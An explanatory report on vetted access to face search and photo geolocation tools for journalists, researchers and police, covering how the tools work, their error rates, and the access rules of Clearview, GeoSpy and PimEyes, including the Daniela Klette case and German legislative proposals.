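# Vetted access to face search and photo geolocation tools for journalists, researchers and police

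## What the tools do and what vetted access means

Face search compares a photographed face with a large collection of images to find other pictures of the same person. Photo geolocation works out where a picture was taken from what it shows, without using location data stored in the file. Both are methods of open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material such as online photographs, video, maps and records. Journalists, human rights researchers and police use them to identify people and check evidence. Stalkers can use them too, so some suppliers and some laws allow only vetted access, which means that people can use the tools only after a check on who they are or what they intend to do.

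### How face search works

Most face search products follow the same steps, which Grother (2026) sets out in *Face Recognition* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that benchmarks this software. The program finds the face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. These lists should be similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The operator has already done this for every face in its collection and stored each list with whatever accompanied the picture, such as a name, a caption or a web page. A search compares the new list with the stored ones, scores each pair for similarity and returns the pictures with the highest scores. The results are lookalikes, and any name comes from the page where a picture appeared.

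Face search can be very good. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a collection of photographs of 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten algorithms, using photographs of himself in shadow, at awkward angles and in full profile. For most of these photographs, the portrait ranked first with a high score, but there were a few on which nearly every algorithm failed.

His portrait was in the collection, however. When a person is not in it, the result depends on a setting. The operator can set a threshold, a minimum score below which the search returns nothing, or ask for a fixed number of candidates, say eight, whatever their scores. With a fixed number, a search for someone who is not in the collection returns eight wrong people, ranked by score.

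A threshold still lets through many false matches when the collection is large. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. If that rate is one in a million and the collection holds a billion faces, an investigator can expect about 1,000 false candidates per search, and the right person may or may not be among them. Grother's own example applies the same rate to a casino with 500 known cheats on file. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms.

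The formula behind both cases is in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. If FMR is the false-match rate and N the number of faces, the chance that a search yields at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is far below one, this probability is very nearly N × FMR, or 1 in 2,000 for the casino. With a billion faces and an FMR of one in a million, at least one false match is practically certain, so the expected number of false matches is more useful.

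Real systems depart from this arithmetic. Operators of large collections can raise the threshold, but they then miss more true matches. To expect only one false candidate when searching a billion faces, they would need a false-match rate of one in a billion. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not compare the searched face with each stored face separately, and some keep the rate of false alarms steady as the collection grows. NIST's 2019 tests also found more false matches among women, East Asians and Africans, the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms.

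Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that collections now range from tens of millions of images to more than 70 billion. To test how collection size affects the people who review search results, they searched sets of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 mugshots for each "culprit", took the closest lookalike from each set, and placed it in a six-person photo lineup. The larger the set, the more often participants picked the innocent lookalike, and the more confident they were. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the mugshots all showed adult Black men and even the largest set was tiny by commercial standards, but earlier studies of the algorithms found an effect in the same direction. Training does not remove the problem. In older research they cite, professional examiners picked the right person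 from eight similar passport photographs only about 70 per cent of the time.

Face search errors have led to arrests. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face search and a photo lineup, although she had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime and the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the suspect. The charges were later dropped.

Vetting users does not change these numbers. The Dutch journalist Henk van Ess would have passed a check on his profession, but he still misidentified a woman using PimEyes, a face search site open to anyone who pays. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* recounts that in March 2022 he searched for the face of a woman in a Russian embassy video and posted the wrong identification on Twitter. He corrected it, but the other woman's picture stayed in the thread.

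### How photo geolocation works

Geolocation starts from clues that differ from place to place. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, world champion of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, located a photo of a country road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed it to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer was Galicia. Casapu uses roads and electricity poles to identify the country, then vegetation, landscape and buildings to identify the region.

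People worked out where photographs were taken long before computers could. Frederick Cook said he had climbed Denali, in Alaska, in 1906 and offered a photograph of the summit as evidence. His critics argued, among other things, that it showed a different mountain.

Some companies now sell software built specifically to work out where a photo was taken. GeoSpy, which its maker has renamed Raven and sells to police, uses features such as vegetation, architecture and the distance between buildings. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) reported that the tool can now identify the home in which someone took an interior photo. It evidently draws on data from the property sites Zillow and Airbnb, so a landlord's old listing may be enough to reveal a tenant's address.

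The alternative is a vision-language model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can be used to locate photos without being adapted for the task. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on 500 Street View scenes. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for Casapu, the best of three human experts. A country is much less precise than a street, but a model can go beyond its first guess. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that uses tools over several steps to locate an image. Investigators also run their own trials, and GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* revisits 500 tests by the investigative group Bellingcat.

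The models' explanations are less reliable than their answers. Talreja and colleagues found that the explanations tend to state a conclusion before giving any reasoning and then list support for it, some of which is not in the picture. This is a bigger problem for investigators than for stalkers, who need only a correct address, because an editor or a court needs evidence that a second person can check. A verifier also has to establish when a photograph was taken and who took it. In the tests behind Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, models did better on location than on date, and worst on who took the photograph. A wrong location often led to errors on the other two.

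### The same search, for good and ill

Geolocation means matching the buildings, road signs or hills in a photo or video to a real place. When a newsroom receives a video of an attack without a source, somebody has to geolocate it before anyone can use it as evidence, because footage from another town or another war often circulates under a false caption.

Face search can identify a suspect. FindClone, a Russian site, charges a few dollars a month to search the social network VKontakte for matching faces. In May 2022, journalists at the Russian outlet IStories started from surveillance footage and used FindClone to help identify a soldier involved in the killing of nine unarmed civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. A reporter then called the soldier's wife, who said the picture was a fake.

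The same site has been used by very different people. AlgorithmWatch reports that when it appeared in 2019, members of the anonymous Russian forum Dvach used it to find the VKontakte pages of women in pornographic videos and escort advertisements. They then swapped advice on how to expose the women to their friends, their families and their children's school friends.

Photo geolocation carries a similar danger, because it can help a stalker find a woman's home. While GeoSpy was open to the public, some people asked for help with stalking specific women, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. The founder pushed back against these requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* points out that removing the GPS data from a photo does not prevent geolocation, and that most people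 do not know this. It also lists investigative journalism among the technology's possible benefits.

### Gates by request, by requester and by country

A supplier that wants to allow the IStories search and stop the Dvach one has to find some difference between them to act on.

A photo geolocation tool can vary the precision of its answer with the request, whoever asks. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that "where is this?" deserves a precise answer for a public landmark and a vaguer one for a private home. It uses three levels of precision: vaguer than a country, a country or city, and an exact site or address. Each of the four unmodified models tested matched the level human annotators thought right less than half the time. The researchers then estimated the proper level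 from a model's internal activity before it answered, and adjusted that activity to steer the answer towards that level. On one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this raised accuracy from 47.3 to 58.5 per cent and cut the share of answers that gave away too much from 43.6 to 30.7 per cent.

Better models may close that gap, but a harder problem would remain because the pictures in legitimate and abusive requests often look the same. A video of a raid on a family's flat shows a private home, and so does a photograph that a stalker has copied from a woman's profile. If a tool screens each request in a way that protects the woman, it also turns away the person documenting the raid.

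A gate by country admits or refuses people according to where they live or bank. FindClone acquired one more or less by accident. AlgorithmWatch found in 2022 that, after Western sanctions, customers had to pay from an account in Russia or a friendly country such as Belarus. Such a rule is easy to run but has little to do with the risk of misuse. It obstructs a Dutch researcher documenting war crimes and lets in a stalker in Moscow.

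Requester-based gating means deciding access by who is asking, not only by what they ask. It lets a supplier admit a journalist with a video of a raid and refuse a stalker, if someone can tell them apart. Suppliers can also combine gates, for example by answering questions about landmarks for everyone but questions about homes only for vetted people.

### The parts of a requester gate

A complete requester gate has seven parts, which come into play in roughly this order.

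1. Proof of identity. The applicant shows that they are the person they say they are, for instance with a passport or a work email address. Their word is not enough. Dvach users advised one another to pose as journalists when they wrote to a woman's relatives, and a sign-up form would be no harder to fool.

2. Eligibility. A vetting body decides whether the applicant qualifies. This may be the supplier, a regulator, an employer or a professional association. It usually asks for a credential, meaning evidence from a third party that a person holds a role or belongs to an organisation. A rule that asks what the applicant is, such as a police officer or the holder of a press card, is a status test.

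3. Purpose. A purpose test asks what the applicant will do with the access. It can admit a freelancer whom no employer vouches for, but someone has to read the plan and judge it, which costs time and leaves room for bias. A status test is quicker, and it reveals nothing about intent. Many officers and reporters have former partners.

4. Scope of access. People who pass the vetting and hold an account are approved users, and they need not all get the same thing. The supplier can limit the number of searches, the collection they cover or the candidates they return. For geolocation it can stop at the city. Access may last for one project or run on indefinitely, and it may go to a person or to an organisation that answers for its members.

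5. Query log. This is a record of who searched for what, and when. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which introduces a test of models' geolocation skills, recommends audit trails for evaluations that let models retrieve information, so that misuse is harder to automate. Logs matter because access leaks. FindClone customers on Dvach offered strangers their leftover searches, 40 at a time, and a check at sign-up could not have caught that. A log is also a list of the people a journalist is investigating, so the choice of who may read it is a serious one.

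6. Withdrawal. The supplier needs grounds for closing an account and some way of learning that they apply. An officer resigns, a press card expires, or a log shows forty searches for one woman.

7. Appeal. An applicant whom the vetting body turns away, or a user who loses an account, can ask someone else to look at the decision again. The person in the photograph has a stake as well, but seldom knows that a search took place.

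A supplier can leave out any of these, and the choice affects who gets access and who can object. The following sections therefore examine who decides in each scheme, on what evidence, and who can appeal.

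## Face search and geolocation products sold only to police and government

The simplest way to restrict who can use these tools is to sell them only to government. Two American companies, Clearview AI and Graylark Technologies, come close to doing this. Clearview sells face search, and Graylark makes the photo geolocation tool GeoSpy, now called Raven. Both started with a wider set of users. Clearview gave up most private customers to settle a lawsuit, and Graylark ended public access after a journalist asked about stalkers.

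### How Clearview lost its private customers

Clearview searches faces gathered from the open web and links to the pages where they appeared. When the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Clearview had collected more than three billion faceprints. At the time, it offered access to private companies and wealthy individuals as well as to law enforcement, according to the civil liberties group ACLU. BuzzFeed News reviewed data on more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies who had used Clearview, some of them to look up their own friends and relatives.

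The ACLU, its Illinois branch and four other groups sued Clearview in May 2020. One of the four, Mujeres Latinas en Acción, works with survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault. The suit relied on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 law that requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before capturing their faceprints. Clearview denied the claims. In August 2021 a judge refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled. The court signed the consent order on 11 May 2022.

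The plaintiffs had sued over how Clearview collected faces, but the settlement mostly restricts who can search them, because BIPA has exemptions, including one for government contractors. Clearview agreed to delete the face templates it had made while it still had private customers, and the plaintiffs accepted that it would make them again under an exemption. Selling to government is therefore both a precaution against stalkers and the way Clearview justifies keeping its collection under Illinois law.

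### Who may hold a Clearview account

The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* has one set of rules for Illinois and another for the rest of the country. Both apply to free and paid access.

| Applicant | Outside Illinois | In Illinois, until 11 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| State or local agency | Yes | No |
| Contractor working for a government agency | Yes | Only for federal agencies or those of other states |
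| Public employee acting outside official duties | No | No |
| Private company or individual | Only under an exception in BIPA | No |

Clearview can still sell to private customers where BIPA does not apply, which includes certain types of business, or where it meets BIPA's requirements on notice and written consent. The second exception is hard to imagine in practice, since the company would need consent from the strangers whose faces are in its collection.

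The nationwide ban on private customers is permanent, though it lapses if a new law allows such sales. The Illinois ban lasts five years from the date of the order, until 11 May 2027. After that, Clearview can sell to the Chicago police, for example, unless the law changes first. Clearview's duty to filter out photographs from Illinois ends at the same time. Illinois residents keep the right to opt out, and Clearview must try to block the faces of those who do from all search results, including those that police see.

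ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* also reports the end of the free trial accounts that Clearview had given to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge or approval. This matters as much as the list of eligible customers, because an officer with such an account passes any test of whether the user is police, but nobody at the department knows there are searches to check.

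Only the parties to the settlement can enforce it. A woman who learned that a private customer had used Clearview to find her could complain to the ACLU, but she could not take the company to court under the settlement.

### How an agency's account works

Clearview's own rules are narrower than the order. Its terms of service, available in a copy that one county edited, define a customer as a government agency doing official work, such as law enforcement, intelligence, public safety or public defence of the accused (Clearview AI, 2024). Contractors and individuals with authority to do that work for an agency also qualify.

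The agency appoints an administrator, who approves each user and gives Clearview a list of approved users. The administrator can read search histories and suspend accounts. Users must complete a training course before their first search, may search only for official government purposes, and may not share a login. They also may not try to identify anyone they know lives in Illinois.

The City of North Port, Florida, proposes to renew its small police department's subscription for two years, according to its *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026). A police commander is the administrator, responsible for "monitoring, managing, and overseeing" the users. The first year costs $11,400 after a 60 per cent discount, and the second $28,500.

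Clearview vets the agency, which vets the individual users. Clearview can require a customer to cooperate with an audit if it suspects misuse, and it can close accounts. But the terms don't require it to act, and it accepts no liability for what users do. Most of the protection therefore depends on the commander, who works alongside the people he is checking.

### How GeoSpy closed to the public

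Graylark restricted GeoSpy without a court order. Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, recounts how Daniel Heinen, then an AI research engineer at a defence company, built it as a side project with his twin brothers and announced it on Reddit. It quickly attracted open-source investigators. The free version promised only the city or region. A paid version compared pictures with more than 46 million street-level images and, the company claimed, could place a photo within a few feet, according to SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?*

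The requests for help with stalking appeared on the company's Discord server, and ZME Science's *This AI probably knows where your photos were taken* quotes Heinen's reply to one of them: "Bro. Wtf. Not in my server." He could rebuke only the people who asked openly, and anyone who uploaded a woman's photo without saying why would have got an answer.

Graylark ended months of public access to its tool in January 2025, after 404 Media contacted the company. Its website then offered the tool to "qualified law enforcement agencies, enterprise users and government entities". SlashGear found the company marketing it as only for law enforcement and government, but TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes the customers as enterprise and government users. "Enterprise" could cover a private security firm or a newspaper group. The published wording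 includes no test of who is qualified, so Graylark has a lot of discretion.

The closure took GeoSpy away from people who used it for journalism and investigations. The Norwegian fact-checkers at Faktisk Verifiserbar, who work mainly on conflict areas, had been using it. Journalists had used it against disinformation in Ghana and the United States, and the investigator Nathaniel Fried had used it to track the cybercrime group LockBit.

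Caution was probably not Graylark's only reason for closing GeoSpy to hobbyists, because police, who were better-funded customers, were already interested. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* quotes an October 2024 email in which an official in the Los Angeles police's robbery and homicide division asked for a single licence for their own use. The department later bought access, as did the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* identified the two from internal emails as the first confirmed police buyers.

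Police have made only modest gains so far, at least in Miami-Dade. Graylark supplied a model trained on the county, but Fakti.bg's *AI tool finds home from interior photo* reports that the sheriff's office described its use as limited and mainly experimental, with no resulting arrests. The tool has since become more powerful. With the interior search that Cox reported in October 2026, a photo of a washing machine and dryer can be enough to find a short-term rental, even if that exact photo was never online. Heinen argues that traffickers use such rentals and that police can turn an unidentified room into a lead. The search works only for properties whose pictures Graylark has, and Airbnb and Zillow object to automated collection of their listings.

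### The exception for the defence

If only the state can search, a defendant is at a disadvantage against the prosecution. Clearview made an exception after one such case.

In 2017, Andrew Conlyn survived a car crash in Fort Myers, Florida, that killed his friend. Prosecutors said Conlyn had been driving and charged him with vehicular homicide. A passer-by had told police, in a conversation recorded on a body camera, that he had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat, but the officers did not take his name. Conlyn's lawyers spent years looking for him. In June 2022 they asked Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, for help, and he agreed on condition that Conlyn would talk to the media if the search worked. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition used to exonerate suspect on trial over traffic fatality*, Clearview found matches within two seconds, and a few phone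 calls led to the man, Vincent Ramirez. Prosecutors dropped the charges within hours of Ramirez's deposition.

That September Clearview released JusticeClearview, which gave public defenders access to its collection. Public defenders are lawyers whom governments in the United States provide for people who cannot afford one. The company argued in its announcement that clearing the innocent and catching the guilty are closely connected, and that defenders could use face search to find witnesses. Ton-That said he wanted to "level the playing field".

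Jerome Greco, a defence lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, called the offer an attempt to counter bad publicity, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI extends database access to US public defenders* (2022). Techdirt's *No, The Solution For Criminal Defendants Is Not More Clearview AI* (2022) argues that the recorded statement in the Conlyn case already created reasonable doubt, and that prosecutors should never have left Conlyn needing to find the witness.

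This criticism of the prosecutors is fair, but it does not defeat the argument for access. They had the recording for years and kept prosecuting until Ramirez testified. A defendant needs a witness more when the prosecutor is unreasonable. In this case the police had access to the sort of tool that could find Ramirez, while the defence had to ask a chief executive for a favour.

*Defense Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), warns that a lawyer who relies on face search for one client may find it harder to attack the method when police use it against the next. It also predicts that cases like Conlyn's will be rare. The two uses carry different risks, because a man wrongly matched as a witness will say that he was never there, while a man wrongly matched as a suspect may be arrested. A lawyer could therefore consistently use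 face search to find witnesses and challenge its use to identify suspects, although a prosecutor would surely point out the apparent contradiction.

Some public defenders cannot accept the offer. NACDL notes that San Francisco forbids most uses of facial recognition by city departments, including the public defender's office.

### Private lawyers and journalists

Clearview's tool is restricted to official work for a public body. A contractor can therefore qualify without being on the public payroll, and a police officer who searches for a neighbour on his day off is breaking the rules. Clearview can check whether users have the right status when an agency signs up, but only the agency is in a position to check later whether their searches are for official work.

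A public defender can have an account. A private lawyer or investigator hired by the defender's office could probably use it too, since the 2024 terms cover people with authority to act for a customer. A private lawyer paid by the defendant does the same work but does not act for a public body, so under the consent order she is a private individual and would need a BIPA exception.

It is also unclear how many public defenders use Clearview. The company is fighting a British privacy fine, and Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports an account by Clearview's lawyer of the customer list in late 2026. According to the lawyer, 190 of the 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and the rest were law enforcement or national security organisations. If that description is exact, none of them was a public defender's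 office.

Journalists are worse off than private lawyers because Clearview has made no exception for them. A reporter with surveillance footage of a killing, like the IStories reporters who identified a soldier in Bucha, could not get an account by showing a press card, an editor's letter or the footage. She would have to ask a public agency to run the search, and that agency may be the one she is investigating. Even if an agency wanted to help, its user would have to show that the search fell within official duties.

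GeoSpy's rules are slightly less restrictive, because they allow enterprises, which can be private, as well as agencies. But a freelancer is neither, and the small groups that used the free version would have to persuade Graylark that they qualify.

### More agencies, and more from each search

Clearview still excludes private users, but its government customers now include more than police detectives. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) placed two orders, worth $30,000 and $15,000, for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane and Yuma. In February 2026 it sought 15 one-year licences, costing $225,000 in total, for intelligence staff, including at its National Targeting Center. Biometric Update, in *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*, could not establish whether CBP had completed the privacy review that such a system normally requires.

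The contract is for "tactical targeting" and "strategic counter-network analysis", which means working out who is connected to whom. Clearview's principles generally limit law enforcement searches to a specified crime or another lawful ground. Network analysis can qualify under another lawful ground, but it is very different from a detective trying to identify a robber from a picture. CBP says it never takes enforcement action solely on the tool's leads, according to an official inventory cited in FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. Several members of Congress have nonetheless introduced a bill to ban CBP and the immigration enforcement agency from using facial recognition. The ban would also cover the face-scanning apps their agents carry.

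Other federal investigators have also sought access. The Bureau of Indian Affairs plans to buy six accounts for a unit that looks for missing and murdered people, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*. Tax investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) bought a $63,000 subscription in March 2026, less than two years after telling federal auditors they had no plans to use such a system. Under an eligibility rule based on official work, all of these agencies qualify without any new decision about whether they should have the tool.

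Clearview has also built a prototype AI assistant, InquiryIQ, that runs after a face search returns results. It browses the web, runs further face searches on the photographs it finds, and collects possible addresses, phone numbers, employers, social media accounts and arrest records. It then produces a "Candidate Graph" of who the person might be and who their associates are. Clearview said it had never pitched or shipped InquiryIQ to customers, that no police force had used it, and that it had no current plans to release it in its present form, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

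Even as a prototype, it raises a problem for the query log. Clearview records the uploaded picture, the purpose and the user for each search. That is enough to reconstruct a search if an investigator follows up the pictures and links it returns. If software follows the links, a supervisor or defence lawyer also needs to know which pages it read, which other faces it searched for and which candidates it rejected. Without those records, an approved search for one suspect could lead to searches for all his friends that don't appear in the log.

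### The case for police-only sale

Supporters of police-only sale can argue that someone has to check a search result, and that police are better equipped to do it. Police can subpoena records, apply for a search warrant and question witnesses, all without publishing a name. A private investigator has few of these powers. Police also have a duty to act on trafficking or child abuse, where a quick answer may get a victim to safety.

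Police and government users also have supervisors, which freelance journalists lack. Their employer knows who they are, can tell the supplier when one leaves and can discipline one who abuses the tool. It can also require a second person to check results. New York police policy calls for another examiner to review each candidate and a supervisor to approve it before it reaches investigators. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* describes a process the IRS set up in 2022, under which a director had to approve every use of facial recognition and keep the record for auditors.

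Outsiders can also monitor public agencies. 404 Media learned of the GeoSpy purchases through public records requests, which don't apply to private detectives. North Port had to post its Clearview contract before signing it. New York's police inspector general made 17 recommendations after examining a department that had carried out about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025.

Finally, police answer to courts. The US Constitution limits what the state may do with a search in ways that it does not limit a private person, and a defendant can challenge the evidence before a judge. If a stalker bought access and ran a search, a judge would probably never hear of it. In New York, a police investigator got round his department's restrictions by having a fire department official run a Clearview search in a case about a pro-Palestinian demonstrator. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition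 oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that a judge found the search clearly contrary to police policy.

These are good reasons to prefer a police customer to an anonymous one, but they depend on checks that often do not take place. In New York, about a third of the searches by the police Intelligence Division in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them. The fire department official had access because he worked for the government. NACDL says prosecutors have rarely told defendants about face searches, although police have used them in hundreds of thousands of cases since 2001, and judges cannot examine undisclosed searches. Police officers can also be stalkers, and dozens are accused of using licence-plate readers to track women.

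The argument is also stronger for some government work than for others. In heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, distinguished locating a photo that is evidence of a serious crime from using the tool in bulk on people whom nobody suspects. Police investigating a robbery and an intelligence unit mapping a network are both doing official government work, and both qualify for an account. But a robbery investigation usually has a case file and may end in a trial, where the defence can ask how police found the suspect. The intelligence unit may never bring a charge, so the people it searches for may never get that chance.

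## Face search open to paying users, and the Klette case

Journalists who can't get a Clearview account can use PimEyes, which searches faces from the open web for anyone who pays. Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month and covers up to 75 faces a day. The customer only has to upload a photograph and tick a few boxes to accept the terms.

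PimEyes says it is for helping people find pictures of themselves, but customers can upload anyone's face. In a legal analysis, *PimEyes User auf den Spuren der RAF*, Bovermann, Fink and Mutter (2024) ask who would need unlimited searches just for that. The chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Wilding and Milmo, in *Met police computers access ‘dangerous’ facial recognition search engine*, that the site only finds the pages that publish a photograph and has no technology to identify people. This is narrowly true, but if the page is a company's staff list, the customer can get a name and a workplace with one click.

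The services barely vet their customers, who also find it hard to check who they are dealing with. In 2025 the publication Indicator sent nine services a questionnaire asking who runs them and how they handle uploaded images. *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (Silverman, 2025) reports that three answered it, including PimEyes, and a fourth replied by email. For the other five, Silverman relied on their websites and on technical traces. Some services would not say who owns them, one used misleading photos for its customer testimonials, and one operates from Iran. Investigators upload pictures of suspects, witnesses and victims to such services. If the owner is anonymous, they can learn what happens to a picture only from the privacy policy, and they have nobody to hold accountable if the service breaks it.

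Checking the results is also up to the customer, and PimEyes doesn't require it. Johanna Wild of Bellingcat told AlgorithmWatch that the biggest risk is a researcher accusing an innocent person of a serious crime based on a face match alone. Her colleague Aric Toler checks moles, scars, freckles and the shape of the ear lobes, then looks for other evidence, such as a matching phone number.

### The exception for children's organisations

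PimEyes has one rule that depends on who is searching. In October 2023 it began blocking searches for children, except by human rights organisations that work on children's behalf. IAPP's *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches* (2023) reports that Gobronidze described the block as part of a "no harm policy" and said the company had already deleted 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for minors. PimEyes must therefore have been able to see what its customers searched for, at least in those cases.

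Very little is known about how PimEyes checks the organisations. There appears to be no public list of those it has approved, and no public account of what evidence they must provide or whether they can appeal. A charity looking for a trafficked child has a good reason to search, but an abuser could register a charity and claim the same reason. Outsiders can't tell whether PimEyes would detect this.

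The block also depends on PimEyes recognising from a photograph that someone is a child, which will be hardest with older teenagers. Once a girl looks like an adult, or becomes one, a stranger can search for her without belonging to any organisation.

### How journalists found Daniela Klette

The best-known search on PimEyes was for Daniela Klette, a fugitive former member of the Red Army Faction (RAF). The RAF was a left-wing militant group that emerged in West Germany in the early 1970s and murdered 33 people. It announced its dissolution in 1998, but Klette and two other former members, Ernst-Volker Staub and Burkhard Garweg, stayed in hiding. Police suspected Klette of a string of robberies to fund her life underground.

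In 2023 a podcast team from the public broadcaster ARD searched for Klette with help from Michael Colborne, a journalist at Bellingcat. BusinessWorld's *Journalists used AI to trace German far-left militant well before police pounced* reports that a PimEyes search with the picture from her wanted notice led to photographs of a much older woman. She called herself Claudia Ivone and, until the pandemic, had been a regular in Berlin's Afro-Brazilian scene, where she practised the martial dance capoeira. Colborne tried many other face comparison tools, kept getting the same result, and told the team, "I strongly recommend that you follow this trace."

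Some of the pictures were on the website of a Berlin capoeira club, so the team had a name, a city and people who might know her. The team passed its finding to the authorities. Police later said that a tip from the public had put them back on Klette's trail in November 2023, but a prosecutor refused to say whether the tip came from the podcast. The journalists clearly had the lead before the police announced their breakthrough. Their search probably led to the arrest, but this has not been confirmed.

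Police arrested Klette in her Berlin flat at the end of February 2024. They found a grenade and other explosives there and had to evacuate two buildings. Her trial began in March 2025, and in May 2026 the regional court in Verden sentenced her to 13 years in prison. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *EX-RAF-Terroristin Klette zu 13 Jahren Haft verurteilt* reports that the case centred on eight robberies, which had brought in more than €2 million. Prosecutors had asked for 15 years and a conviction for attempted murder but got neither. Her lawyers argued that there was no proof she had taken part in the robberies, only of a weapons offence.

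### Why German police could not run the same search

Police had been looking for Klette for decades. A PimEyes subscription costs less than a tank of petrol, but Friedo de Vries, head of the state criminal police in Lower Saxony, said his investigators had no legal basis for searching the internet by face. heise online's *Debate about facial recognition* reports that he wanted the police to have their own tool, independent of PimEyes and Clearview, for crimes that carry more than a year in prison. A police union's chairman complained that officers were not allowed to use technology that anyone could operate from home.

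German police use face search, but only on their own collections, such as the photographs they take of suspects. To search more widely, they need a statute that authorises the intrusion, and Bovermann and colleagues conclude that none existed. Uploading a suspect's picture to PimEyes would also conflict with the EU's data protection rules for police. Bovermann and colleagues think the journalist's search broke data protection law too, but they do not discuss the exemptions that EU law allows for journalism.

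Police could still use the result. German courts mostly reject the American doctrine that bars evidence derived from an illegal search. If private people obtained evidence unlawfully, the courts exclude it only in extreme cases, such as torture. Investigators must weigh how serious the breach was against how serious the crime is, and an armed robbery will usually outweigh an upload to PimEyes. Bovermann and colleagues compare such a tip to the CDs of stolen bank data that informants have sold to German tax authorities.

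This leaves a large gap in the restriction on police. The authorities were offering at least €150,000 for information leading to Garweg and Staub, which gives a stranger a good reason to buy a subscription and search for them. Police can then act on a search they could not lawfully have run, and no supervisor approves the search or keeps a record of it. If the stranger names the wrong person, the police may catch the mistake, but the stranger may already have posted the name online.

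### Visits to PimEyes from London police computers

The police in London did have access to PimEyes. Wilding and Milmo used a freedom of information request to find that Metropolitan Police computers had visited the site 2,337 times in one three-month period. The force's approved facial recognition tools searched only watchlists of wanted people and needed a senior officer's permission. Any officer or member of staff could open PimEyes without either safeguard, and the force kept no official record of the searches.

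The force replied that it had clear policies on facial recognition and that people who visited the site may not have used the tool. It then blocked PimEyes, saying this strengthened existing safeguards. The force is right that a visit isn't a search, and some staff may only have been curious. But without a query log, no one could show how many visits were innocent.

Nearly every other British force refused to answer similar requests, so it is hard to say whether London was unusual. The National Police Chiefs' Council had advised forces to neither confirm nor deny any visits, noting that PimEyes had "received negative press before". Gobronidze said he knew of no official use by British police.

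### The German bills on police face search

In Germany, the Klette case became an argument for changing the law. In a bill, the opposition Christian Democrats in Lower Saxony's state parliament called it untenable that police could not compare a face with images on the internet when private individuals could.

After several terrorist attacks in 2024, the governing coalition had already proposed a security package that would have allowed such searches, but it failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The coalition collapsed before it could try again, and its successor presented three new bills in April 2026. They would let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police search publicly accessible online images by face, and let the migration office do the same to identify asylum seekers. Biometric Update's *German gov’t retries pitch to let police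 use facial recognition on social media* quotes the government's assurance that there would be no permanent database and no live surveillance through public cameras. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig argued that the change would only speed up searches that officers may already do by hand.

The comparison with searching by hand is weak because an officer can look through a suspect's friends' holiday photos, but not several billion pictures of everyone else. Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* reports that eco, an association of about 1,000 internet companies, also opposed the plan, calling it a "blueprint for digital mass surveillance". *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) reports that more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the package by its first reading in the Bundestag, Germany's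 federal parliament, in July.

The promise to avoid a permanent database is an attempt to stay within EU law. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping (copying faces indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance footage). The ban applies regardless of who the customer is.

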